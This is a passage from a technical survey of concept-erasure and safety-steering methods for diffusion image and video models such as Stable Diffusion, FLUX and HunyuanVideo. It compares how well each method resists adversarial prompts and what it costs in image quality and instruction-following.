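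Erasing narrower concepts reduced output quality much less. For Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for ESD, while FID rose only to 16.96 and CLIPScore was 0.308. For churches, they succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 60% for ESD. Retraining the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required many more layers. A stronger attack that needs access to the model succeeded more often against every target, at rates of 24% to 48%.

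AdvUnlearn is slow because its inner search runs 30 steps for every training step. Each training step takes 79 seconds on an A6000 GPU, so the full 1,000 steps would take about 22 hours, although Chen and colleagues measured ten hours in their benchmark. Cutting the search to a single step reduces the 22 hours to under three and a half, but raises the attack success rate from 21% to 29%.

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, reduced the time to four minutes per concept. They found that a quick search tends to return inputs that represent the concept poorly, so the model trains on weak examples. Their method S-GRACE uses the original text encoder to keep a quick search close to the concept's meaning. Its outer update only compares vectors, without running the denoiser.

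### DES: sending unsafe prompts somewhere else

Distorting Embedding Space (DES) trains the encoder on 6,911 pairs of ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, without the inner search (Ahn and Jung, *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, NeurIPS 2025). Ahn and Jung expected the vectors of adversarial prompts to lie in the same region as those of plainly worded unsafe prompts, so that moving the region would move both.

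The program first picks a destination for each unsafe prompt. It compares the prompt's vector $u_i$ with the vectors of all the safe prompts and takes the least similar one, $s_i^*$. Even these safe vectors turned out to have some similarity to the vector $n$ for "nudity", so the program subtracts that direction:

$$t_i=s_i^*-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Training then reduces three losses, in which a tilde marks a vector from the encoder being trained:

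$$L_u=1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i),\qquad L_n=1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0)$$

$$L_s=\bigl[1-\cos(\tilde s_i,s_i)\bigr]+\Bigl[1-\cos\Bigl(\tilde s_i+\alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert},\,s_i\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term moves unsafe prompts to their destinations. The second gives the word "nudity" the same direction as the empty prompt, $e_0$, which leaves it without meaning. The third keeps safe prompts where they were. Its second bracket is larger for prompts that have little to do with nudity, so borderline prompts can move more.

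DES moves unsafe prompts toward the least similar safe prompt, so it isn't designed to keep the rest of the scene. One adversarial prompt in the paper produced a painting of a fox. That may be fine for someone who wanted pornography, but many I2P prompts come from people who wanted something else, and they may also get an unrelated picture.

Training Stable Diffusion's text encoder takes two 45-second passes over the data on a server with A100 GPUs. The often-quoted total of 90 seconds applies only to this small encoder. T5-XXL, a much larger encoder that some newer models use, took 160 minutes per pass because it didn't fit in the GPUs' memory.

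Ahn and Jung compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested every method with the same ready-made adversarial prompts, and also with prompts tailored to each model by exploiting access to it.

| Method | Exposed body parts, I2P | Attack success, ready-made | Attack success, tailored | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 851 | 78.0% | 75.7% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
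| UCE | 216 | 23.6% | 37.0% | 16.99 | 26.16 |
| ESD | 105 | 15.4% | 28.3% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | 21 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 21.14 | 24.78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 16 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

DES is about as safe as AdvUnlearn, scores better on harmless prompts, and needs only a small fraction of the training. In the hardest of the tailored tests, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against DES and 19.7% against AdvUnlearn, so both are still vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights.

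Only one of the 16 detections that remained with DES was of a sexual body part. The other 15 were of feet, bellies and armpits, down from 482 with the original model. DES therefore removed 97% of these harmless detections, more than the 86% that RECE removed in its developers' test.

Image editing is a harder test for any change to the text encoder, because the uploaded picture doesn't pass through the encoder. Ahn and Jung gave adversarial prompts to a version of Stable Diffusion that repaints part of a picture. It produced unsafe results 58% of the time with its original encoder, 22% with AdvUnlearn and 20% with DES. NudeNet had already flagged 16% of the uploaded pictures, so the model added little nudity when it used DES.

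DES can also cover other harms. After it was trained on another 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal activities, the average share of inappropriate images in six I2P categories fell from 30% to 2%, compared with 5% for AdvUnlearn. This version had a worse FID, 19.10, and a CLIPScore of 24.90.

### SafeText and TEA

DES and AdvUnlearn both specify what an unsafe prompt should turn into. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) only requires the prompt's new vector to differ from the old one. Training rewards the encoder for making the two vectors perpendicular and penalises it for moving the vectors of safe prompts. The training uses 30,000 prompts of each kind and, like DES, never runs the denoiser.

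SafeText uses perpendicular vectors because of an experiment that changed prompt vectors by the same amount in two ways. Rotating the vectors of unsafe prompts removed 99% of the nudity, while stretching them removed only 36%. Harmfulness therefore depends mostly on a vector's direction. For safe prompts, both changes altered the picture considerably, so SafeText preserves both the length and direction of their vectors.

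SafeText removed 98% to 100% of nude body parts across seven sets of unsafe prompts, compared with 89% to nearly 100% for AdvUnlearn. Its pictures for safe prompts also stayed much closer to the original model's. On COCO captions, the FID relative to the original model's pictures was 28.4 for SafeText and 48.6 for AdvUnlearn. These values look high partly because Hu and colleagues used only 1,000 captions, and FID rises when the sample is small.

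TEA (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needs far less data, and the whole process takes five seconds. A language model wrote 50 unsafe prompts and five safe counterparts for each. For example, "A topless woman in garden" is paired with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the vectors of unsafe prompts from those of safe ones. Training adjusts the encoder until the discriminator can no longer do so, while another loss keeps the safe vectors close to their original positions.

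The researchers justify this with a bound much like the theorem behind SPOT:

$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12\,d$$

$R_c$ and $R_a$ are the chances that an unsafe prompt and a safe counterpart, respectively, produce the concept. The distance $d$ measures how well the best available classifier could separate the two kinds of vectors, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If $d = 0$, unsafe prompts are no more likely than safe ones to produce the concept. But the bound covers only prompts like those in the training pairs, so resistance to adversarial prompts has to be tested experimentally.

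In those experiments, TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn were effectively tied on safety on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with average attack success rates of 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.4%. TEA's CLIPScore of 30.7 was slightly above DES's 30.5 and well above AdvUnlearn's 29.2, while the original model scored 31.5. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the attack success rate from 43% to 7%, much further than DES, which reduced it to 25%. However, TEA lowered CLIPScore by 1.1, while DES hardly changed it.

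TEA applies the discriminator to every word in the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues restricted it to the words that name the concept, the average attack success rate on version 1.4 rose from 1% to 12%. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry some information about "nude". Editing only the vector for "nude" leaves that information for the denoiser to use.

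### What FID and CLIPScore miss

DES removes nearly all nudity, takes almost no compute to train, and has a better FID than the original model. But *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) showed that DES also makes the model worse at following instructions.

They used TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions about the picture. For "two red apples on a blue plate", the questions might be whether there is a plate, what colour it is, how many apples there are, and whether they are on the plate. A model that can read images answers the questions, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt. A picture with three apples but everything else right would score 75 on these four questions. The full test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions.

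Yousaf and colleagues tested ten versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including these eight. The attack success rate is an average over four adversarial sets and the sexual prompts in I2P. SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting.

| Method | TIFA | TIFA, food | TIFA, counting | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 67.6% |
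| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 17.51 | 26.0 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 21.85 | 25.5 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 16.23 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 21.69 | 24.6 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 20.67 | 23.9 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 24.87 | 23.8 | 7.4% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 15.93 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

DES improved FID by a point and lowered CLIPScore by a point, which most readers would take as no real change. But its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, or 6.2%, with drops of 13 points on food, 9 on materials and about 1 on spatial relations. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score fell by 13 points overall and 19 on counting.

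FID doesn't capture this loss because it ignores prompts. CLIPScore does better than Yousaf and colleagues suggest. It ranks all ten versions in the same order as TIFA, apart from the tie between SLD and DES. It reflects the overall loss, but its scale is so compressed that a one-point drop looks negligible.

CLIPScore is much less useful for locating the damage. DES's score stayed near 0.30 in every category of prompt, even food, so a developer who looked only at CLIPScore would not notice that the edited model had become bad at drawing meals.

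AdvUnlearn's 0.4% attack success rate in the table comes from a test with ready-made prompts. The 21% in its own paper comes from a test with prompts tailored to the edited model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Why detail disappears: embedding collapse

Yousaf and colleagues looked for the cause in the text encoder's vectors (embeddings). Most of these methods protect harmless prompts one at a time, by keeping each new vector close to its old one, but small shifts in different directions can still change how the vectors relate to each other. The researchers found two such changes, which they call semantic collapse.

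One is a loss of embedding spread, which means that the vectors move closer together. After scaling $B$ prompt vectors $z_i$ to length 1, the spread is their average squared distance from their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Suppose two prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5) and their spread is 0.5. If an edit moves the second vector to (0.28, 0.96), the mean becomes (0.64, 0.48) and the spread falls to 0.36, or 72% of its original value. AdvUnlearn reduced the spread of the TIFA prompts by about the same proportion, while DES kept 80% of it.

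The other change is in which prompts are neighbours. Before the edit, the five prompts closest to "three golden retrievers" might all concern dogs or small numbers of animals. Neighbourhood overlap compares the old list of neighbours, $N_0$, with the new one, $N_\theta$:

$$J=\frac{|N_0\cap N_\theta|}{|N_0\cup N_\theta|}$$

If four of the five neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain six distinct prompts in total, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If three stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. DES had an average overlap of 0.52.

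Within DES, TIFA scores fell further in the prompt categories that kept less of their spread or had less neighbourhood overlap. The fall in score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of spread that remained and −0.90 with neighbourhood overlap. Food prompts kept the least spread, 68% of the original, and their score fell the most.

These are correlations across about a dozen prompt categories for one method, and food is an extreme case that may account for much of their strength. They don't show that collapse causes the loss of detail. AdvUnlearn's overlap, 0.50, is nearly the same as DES's, but its TIFA score is 8.5 points lower, so overlap can't explain the difference between them, though spread might. MACE changes the denoiser and leaves the text encoder alone, yet it scored even lower than AdvUnlearn, so detail can evidently disappear without any collapse of the prompt vectors.

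### SAGE: keeping the vectors apart

A better test of the explanation is to prevent the collapse and see whether the detail returns. Yousaf and colleagues did this with SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), which is unrelated to another 2025 erasure method of the same name. SAGE uses the same 6,911 training pairs and losses as DES, and adds two new losses.

The first new loss is $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, where $S_0$ is the spread under the original encoder and $S_\theta$ the spread under the new one. It penalises the encoder for moving the vectors closer together but not for moving them apart. On a smaller set of test prompts, a version that penalised both had an attack success rate of 2.4% instead of 1.1%, probably because it gave the encoder less room to move unsafe prompts.

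The second loss is meant to preserve how similar each harmless prompt is to its nearest neighbours, relative to other such pairs. For each harmless prompt, the program pairs it with the 15 most similar prompts under the original encoder. The loss is one minus the correlation between these pairs' similarities before and after the edit, so it is zero if the pairs keep their relative distances.

On its own, this loss would restore some of what DES removes, because harmless prompts are also slightly similar to "nudity". SAGE therefore adds the nudity vector to every new vector before measuring the similarities. Without this adjustment, the attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3% on the smaller test set and reached 14% on one of the adversarial sets.

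SAGE restored most of the lost detail. TIFA rose from 71.6 with DES to 75.4, within a point of the original model, and the food score recovered almost completely. The attack success rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES and 67.6% for the original. SAGE kept 96% of the original spread and had a neighbourhood overlap of 0.63.

Other tests of instruction-following gave similar results. On GenEval, which checks for single objects, pairs of objects, colours and counts, the original model scored 60.8, SAGE 59.8, DES 56.7 and AdvUnlearn 54.2. The differences were larger on 100 prompts that averaged 66 words, where the scores were 56.1, 53.0, 44.5 and 34.0, in the same order. DES and AdvUnlearn therefore harm instruction-following most for people who write long, detailed prompts.

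Of the two new losses, the one protecting the spread raised TIFA to 74.5 on its own, and the one protecting the neighbourhoods raised it to 76.0. The latter is better than the 75.4 with both, which is not quite what the theory suggests. Using both is safer than using the neighbourhood loss alone, which had an attack success rate of 1.7%. Either loss recovers most of the detail, which supports the view that the arrangement of the vectors matters but doesn't show which aspect of it is important.

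SAGE's 1.2% is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers chose to protect 15 neighbours after trying seven values on samples of the same prompt sets they used for the final test. The other six values gave rates between 1.4% and 4.1%, with no clear pattern. Even 4% would be a large improvement on the original model, but several times DES's rate. But SAGE did better than AdvUnlearn in a tailored test, with a rate of 1.3% to 2.3%, depending on the classifier, compared with 2.6% to 6.8%.

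It was less successful on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. The attack success rate averaged 12.2% and reached 31% on the worst set, and TIFA fell by 3.4 points.

Erasing more kinds of content may also bring back some of the loss in output quality. When Yousaf and colleagues trained SAGE on violence and illegal activities as well as nudity, the share of inappropriate images in six I2P categories fell from 30.1% to 1.4%, but CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9. They didn't report TIFA for this version. In their main comparison, methods with CLIPScores between 24.6 and 25.5 had TIFA scores of about 70 to 74, so the broader version may lose much of the detail that SAGE was meant to preserve.

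SAGE doesn't slow image generation, and its new losses use only prompt vectors, so it should take little longer to train than DES. It still needs a list of unwanted concepts in advance, and it can't help methods that change only the denoiser.

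## FLUX and text-to-video models: whether the methods carry over

Most of the results so far come from versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net and a CLIP text encoder. Newer image models such as FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image have different designs, as do most video models. Prompt filters, prompt rewriters and image checkers still work with these models because they run outside the denoiser. Methods that edit or steer the denoiser depend on its design, so many of them need to be rebuilt for the newer models.

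### Predicting a velocity instead of noise

These models use flow matching, which trains the denoiser on straight lines between images and noise. For an image $x_0$, noise $\epsilon$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the training mixture is

$$z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The denoiser predicts the velocity $u$, which is the direction in which the mixture moves as $t$ grows. Training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert u_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\right]$$

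To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity. Because the paths are fairly straight, the sampler can take fewer, larger steps.

This changes less than it seems to. Rearranging the first formula gives $\epsilon=z_t+(1-t)\,u$, so a program can convert a velocity into a noise prediction. For two prompts, the $z_t$ terms cancel:

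$$\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing=(1-t)\,(u_c-u_\varnothing)$$

Guidance and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) both rely on such differences, so their formulas also work with velocities. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests of double projections because they considered it incompatible with flow matching, but several other groups have adapted it.

Fixed thresholds carry over less well, because the factor $1-t$ changes the size of these differences from step to step. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses such a threshold to decide where to act. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested SLD on FLUX, where its Max setting reduced the number of exposed body parts in I2P pictures from 605 to 362. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the deterministic sampling of flow models, but Stable Diffusion often runs with deterministic samplers too. The settings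 were at least part of the problem, because new ones reduced the count to 218, though they also made the pictures blurry.

Results for ESD also vary with the adaptation. One version removed only 16% of the exposed body parts on FLUX, while another reduced the share of nude pictures on Z-Image by 83%. *GEM* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled which weights to train or which settings to use when applying ESD to these models. A poor score for an older method on FLUX may therefore be due more to the adaptation than to the method.

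### Text and image in the same layers

In Stable Diffusion, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt vectors from the text encoder. FLUX has no separate cross-attention. Its transformer puts the text tokens and image patches into one sequence, and each layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}Q_{\text{text}}\\Q_{\text{image}}\end{pmatrix},\quad K=\begin{pmatrix}K_{\text{text}}\\K_{\text{image}}\end{pmatrix},\quad V=\begin{pmatrix}V_{\text{text}}\\V_{\text{image}}\end{pmatrix}$$

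Words and patches can influence one another, so the vector for "nudity" changes from layer to layer and picks up information from the picture. This is a problem for Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and its successors, which assume that each layer receives a known, fixed vector for the word. MACE and the ESD-x version of ESD also target cross-attention layers. *GEM* left out Receler and STEREO because the methods or their available code didn't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

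FLUX has a second text encoder, T5, which is much larger than CLIP. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated that T5's output for a prompt contains about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's. They also found that T5's vectors for single words are a poor guide to meaning. The three words nearest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

This affects methods that measure how close a prompt is to a list of unsafe phrases. SAFREE, which removes the unsafe part of the prompt's vectors, eliminated only 27% of the exposed body parts on FLUX and lowered CLIPScore by more than two points. Retraining the text encoder also becomes harder. Replacing the CLIP encoder leaves T5 unchanged, and with a method like DES, retraining T5 takes hours instead of seconds.

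### Models distilled to run faster

Distillation trains a model to produce in one prediction what another model produces in several. FLUX.1 dev, the version most researchers use, takes the guidance scale as an input and makes one prediction per step instead of two. FLUX.1 schnell is distilled further and needs only one to four steps.

Steering adds relatively more computation to a distilled model. FLUX.1 dev doesn't make the separate empty-prompt prediction that a negative prompt normally replaces, so using a negative prompt should roughly double the generation time. Negative prompts still work well against nudity: in tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, they left 163 exposed body parts, close to the 146 left by the team's own method.

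With only a few steps, a safeguard also has fewer chances to correct the picture. SLD's medium setting starts after ten steps, so it would never act on a four-step model. A weight edit adds no steps, but the fast version has its own weights, which the developer has to edit and test separately. Results from FLUX.1 dev with 28 steps don't show how well a safeguard would work on the fast version.

### EraseAnything: training against the concept's attention

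Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EraseAnything*, developed the first erasure method designed for these models. It trains an adapter with two losses that erase the concept. One is ESD's loss with velocities in place of noise. The other penalises the attention that the rest of the sequence pays to the concept's words:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{concept}}W_{\text{attn}}[:,:,i]$$

Here $W_{\text{attn}}$ holds the attention weights after the softmax, and column $i$ measures how strongly word $i$ influences everything else. Setting the column to zero during generation can remove the concept without training, but only if the prompt uses the expected word. EraseAnything therefore trains the model to ignore the concept and shuffles the words of the training prompts so the model doesn't just learn word positions.

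Two other losses protect unrelated content. One keeps the velocity predictions for harmless prompts unchanged. The other makes the attention pattern of the erased word resemble those of unrelated words and differ from that of a synonym. A language model picks the unrelated words because T5's vectors aren't reliable for this. Minimising the second loss as Fan and colleagues print it would have the opposite effect, so the fraction is probably inverted.

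The erasing and protecting losses often pull the weights in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues' newer version, EraseAnything++, limits how much harm an erasing step may do. If $g_e$ and $g_p$ are the gradients of the erasing and protecting losses, it changes the weights in the direction opposite to

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-g_e\cdot g_p-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

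Suppose $g_e=(-1,1)$ and $g_p=(1,0)$. Following $g_e$ alone would increase the protecting loss. With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives $\lambda=1$ and $d=(0,1)$, which removes the part of the step that causes the increase and keeps the rest. A small positive $\varepsilon$ lets the protecting loss rise slightly, so that training doesn't stall when the two gradients point in almost opposite directions. Computing both gradients would double the work, so the program estimates $\lambda$ from how the protecting loss changed after the last step.

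Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compared these methods on nudity with FLUX.1 dev. They took most of the figures for other methods from Gao and colleagues' paper. Minimalist, introduced in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), switches off selected neurons instead of fine-tuning the weights.

| Method | Exposed body parts, I2P | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore |
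|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| Minimalist | 362 | 22.47 | 30.08 |
| Concept Ablation | 344 | 22.66 | 29.05 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 146 | 21.70 | 30.04 |

EraseAnything removed 67% of the exposed body parts with little damage to harmless pictures. UCE removed more, but its low CLIPScore means its pictures often didn't match their captions. EraseAnything was less reliable on objects. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 29% of pictures on average, rising to 80% for churches and 85% for French horns. EraseAnything also needs new training for every concept.

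### Differential Vector Erasure: steering without training

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) needs no training. At each step it makes one prediction for the user's prompt, one for the unwanted concept and one for a harmless anchor, such as "dressed" for "nudity". With $v=-u$ for the direction from noise towards the image, the difference between the last two is

$$\Delta v=v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{concept}}$$

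DVE then measures how far the user's own velocity points along this difference:

$$s=\frac{v_{\text{user}}\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

A strongly negative $s$ means that the picture is heading towards the unwanted concept. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, DVE corrects the velocity:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{user}}+\gamma\,(\tau-s)\,\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

The default settings are $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$. The correction leaves a harmless prompt with $s=-5$ unchanged. It raises $s=-20$ to $-5$, which weakens the pull towards the concept, and $s=-40$ to $+35$, which moves the picture towards the anchor.

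The threshold provides most of the protection for harmless pictures. When the researchers added the difference at every step regardless of $s$, only 22 exposed body parts remained, but FID rose to 41.54 and CLIPScore fell to 24.83. With a threshold of zero, 52 exposed body parts remained and FID was 23.66.

DVE also resisted adversarial prompts better than EraseAnything. Across six sets of these prompts, attacks succeeded 31% to 98% of the time against the original model, 11% to 67% against EraseAnything and 5% to 17% against DVE. In tests with 12 kinds of object, the erased object was recognisable in 3.3% of DVE's pictures, down from 88.3%, while classifiers still recognised the other objects in 86.3% of pictures. When DVE was applied to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same settings, the number of exposed body parts fell from 277 to 77.

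The main drawback is the time per image, which rose from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds on RTX 4090 hardware. This is the threefold increase one would expect from making three predictions per step instead of one. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it:

| Version | Seconds per image | Exposed body parts | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5.45 | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
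| Full DVE | 16.37 | 146 | 21.70 | 30.04 |
| First 8 of 28 steps only | 8.56 | 212 | 22.22 | 30.32 |
| Stored differences | 5.49 | 226 | 25.27 | 29.45 |

The last version calculates $\Delta v$ in advance, averages it over two example prompts and reuses it for every picture. It removes 63% of the exposed body parts with almost no extra time, but harmless pictures get noticeably worse. Correcting only the early steps does less damage but still takes 57% longer.

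Each additional concept adds two predictions per step, so full DVE would need seven to cover three concepts. Erasing three objects at once also reduced recognition of the other objects to 71.7%. DVE can work in image editing even when the unwanted content is already in the uploaded picture, but the only evidence is example pictures.

### Double projections on FLUX

Double projections erase a concept with a formula that leaves a list of retained concepts unchanged. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the embedding layers, where words first become vectors, rather than the joint attention layers. These vectors don't yet contain the information about word position that interfered with the edit on Stable Diffusion.

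They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. The objects were recognisable in 90.6% of the original model's pictures, but in only 1.0% after erasure with double projections and 23.9% with UCE. Recognition of the other nine objects fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points with double projections and 2.2 with UCE. UCE did far less damage here than in Gao and colleagues' tests, perhaps because of where it edited the model, although the two groups also erased different concepts.

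Double projections are the fastest way to remove a named object from FLUX, since they take seconds to apply and add no time per image. The test didn't cover nudity or violence.

As with Stable Diffusion, erasure on FLUX isn't final: *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found that erased content can be recovered.

### OPSD-Erase: training on the model's own samples

An edited model soon produces half-finished pictures that differ from the original model's. If it was trained only on the original model's pictures, it may behave unpredictably when it runs on its own. To address this, *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the edited model on its own half-finished pictures.

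The model being trained first generates a picture in ten steps from a prompt for the unwanted concept, $c$. The program saves the latent $z_j$ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then shows what the next step should be for a safe prompt $c'$, which differs only in its main subject. With $\mu$ for the latent after the next step, training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j\tfrac12\,\lVert\mu_\theta(z_j,c)-\mu_{\text{original}}(z_j,c')\rVert^2\right]$$

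Harmless prompts go through the same process, except that both models receive the same prompt. This keeps the edited model close to the original on ordinary requests. The method works with noise or velocity predictions, because either one determines the next latent.

The researchers tested it on Z-Image, a flow-matching model released in 2025. GenEval again measures how well the pictures follow instructions.

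| Method | Nude pictures, I2P | Four adversarial sets | GenEval | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10.6% | 18–46% | 61.2 | 28.5 |
| ESD, adapted | 1.8% | 0.5–19% | 54.1 | 27.6 |
| DVE | 1.5% | 0.9–7.6% | 53.6 | 27.9 |
| OPSD-Erase | 1.1% | 0–2.8% | 59.1 | 27.5 |

OPSD-Erase was the safest overall and lost only two points on GenEval. DVE lost almost eight, even though its CLIPScore hardly changed. DVE may therefore have lost detail on FLUX despite its good FID and CLIPScore, as happened with retrained text encoders.

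OPSD-Erase also handled longer lists of concepts well. When it erased ten kinds of object at once, a model that reads images found none of them in the test pictures, and GenEval fell by only about one point. Erasing the ten one after another worked equally well. Erasing seven broad kinds of harm was harder. The share of unsafe I2P pictures fell from 12.2% to 4.1%, while GenEval fell to 55.2. The adapted ESD reduced unsafe pictures to 1.3%, but its GenEval score of 14.5 means it had largely stopped following prompts.

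On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase reduced the share of nude pictures on I2P from 34.7% to 0.5% and lowered CLIPScore by 0.2. AdvUnlearn left 1.7% of the pictures nude and lowered CLIPScore by 2.0.

It is less clear that training on the model's own samples explains these results. Zheng and colleagues measured how far several edited models deviated from the safe step, and OPSD-Erase deviated least, but they compared it only with Concept Ablation, UCE and SPM. ESD, which they left out of this comparison, also trains on half-finished pictures from the model being edited, so the safe target and the harmless prompts may account for much of the improvement. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) had already applied similar training to flow-matching models in August.

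OPSD-Erase takes more computation to train than methods that use a fixed set of pictures, because it keeps generating new ones during training. Once trained, it adds little or nothing to the time it takes to generate each image. It was not tested on FLUX or with image editing.

### Why video is harder

A video model generates dozens of frames together, and its attention layers compare positions across all of them, so computation grows faster than the number of frames. A safeguard that triples generation time is therefore much less practical for video than for images, and a checker that rejects a finished video wastes far more computation than one that rejects an image.

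Fan and colleagues warn that a concept erased from the first frame of a video can return in later frames through the attention between them. Some harms, such as an assault, may be obvious from the movement but not from any single frame.

Another difficulty is that many video models use a language model to expand a short request into a detailed description before generating the video. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *T2VUnlearning* that a model trained to forget the short phrase "beagle dog" could still generate beagles when the prompt added a setting.

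### T2VUnlearning: erasing a concept from a video model

T2VUnlearning trains small adapters after each joint attention layer, using ESD's target with velocities. A language model expands the training prompts as it would expand users' requests. Two more losses limit the damage to other content. For the first, the method uses attention weights to find parts of the video that have little to do with the concept, and the loss discourages the adapters from changing them. The second preserves a related concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity.

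Ye and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of CogVideoX and on HunyuanVideo, all open models from 2024. Training took two to four hours per concept on a single V100 GPU. The adapters are small, so they should add little to the time it takes to generate each video.

They also adapted SAFREE to HunyuanVideo themselves and reran it. The table gives the results on that model. Object class measures how often the requested object appears, and subject consistency measures how similar the subject looks from frame to frame.

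| Method | Nude frames, detailed prompts | Nude frames, adversarial set | Object class | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 78.1% | 69.9% | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Negative prompt | 55.4% | 56.7% | 91.9 | 93.5 |
| SAFREE | 48.4% | 50.5% | 48.5 | 94.9 |
| T2VUnlearning | 12.7% | 20.7% | 87.0 | 94.7 |

T2VUnlearning removed 84% of the nude frames on detailed prompts and 70% on the adversarial set, with little effect on the other two scores. SAFREE removed 38% and 28%, and sometimes generated people when the prompt asked for an object. Having to adapt SAFREE to this model may partly explain its weaker results. On CogVideoX, which SAFREE already supported, it removed 43% of the nude frames on detailed prompts at both model sizes, while T2VUnlearning removed 65% and 73%.

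Expanding the training prompts was essential. Without it, 50.7% of HunyuanVideo's frames still showed nudity. Leaving out the loss for related concepts reduced nudity further, to 8.4%, but the object class score fell to 68.4. Stronger erasure also lowered both, to 1.2% of frames and a score of 73.5.

Erasing objects from the smaller CogVideoX did more harm. Recognition of the erased object fell from 78% to 8%, but recognition of nine other objects also fell, from 78% to 54%. SAFREE lowered recognition of the other objects by about as much, and the erased object was still recognisable in 38% of frames.

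These figures count frames, so it is hard to judge how many videos are safe. If 12.7% of frames show nudity, at least 12.7% of videos contain some, and the share could be much higher if many videos have only a few frames with nudity. A detector that examines each frame separately can also miss harm that depends on movement.

Subject consistency doesn't measure movement either, since a frozen video would get a perfect score. Fan and colleagues say that VideoEraser, another erasure method for video, often produces almost motionless clips in which the requested action never happens. They also say that T2VUnlearning can remove the main subject along with the unwanted concept. They are promoting a competing method, but the measures in the table could miss both faults.

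Their own EraseAnything++ tries to avoid these problems on Open-Sora, an open video model. It applies the full set of image losses to the first frame, so that the video starts without the unwanted concept, and then applies similar losses across all frames. They report better erasure and smoother videos than with earlier methods. A clean first frame offers less protection when the harm begins later, for example if a clothed person undresses halfway through. The method then depends on the losses applied across all frames.

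## LLaDA and Dream: safety training for diffusion models that write text

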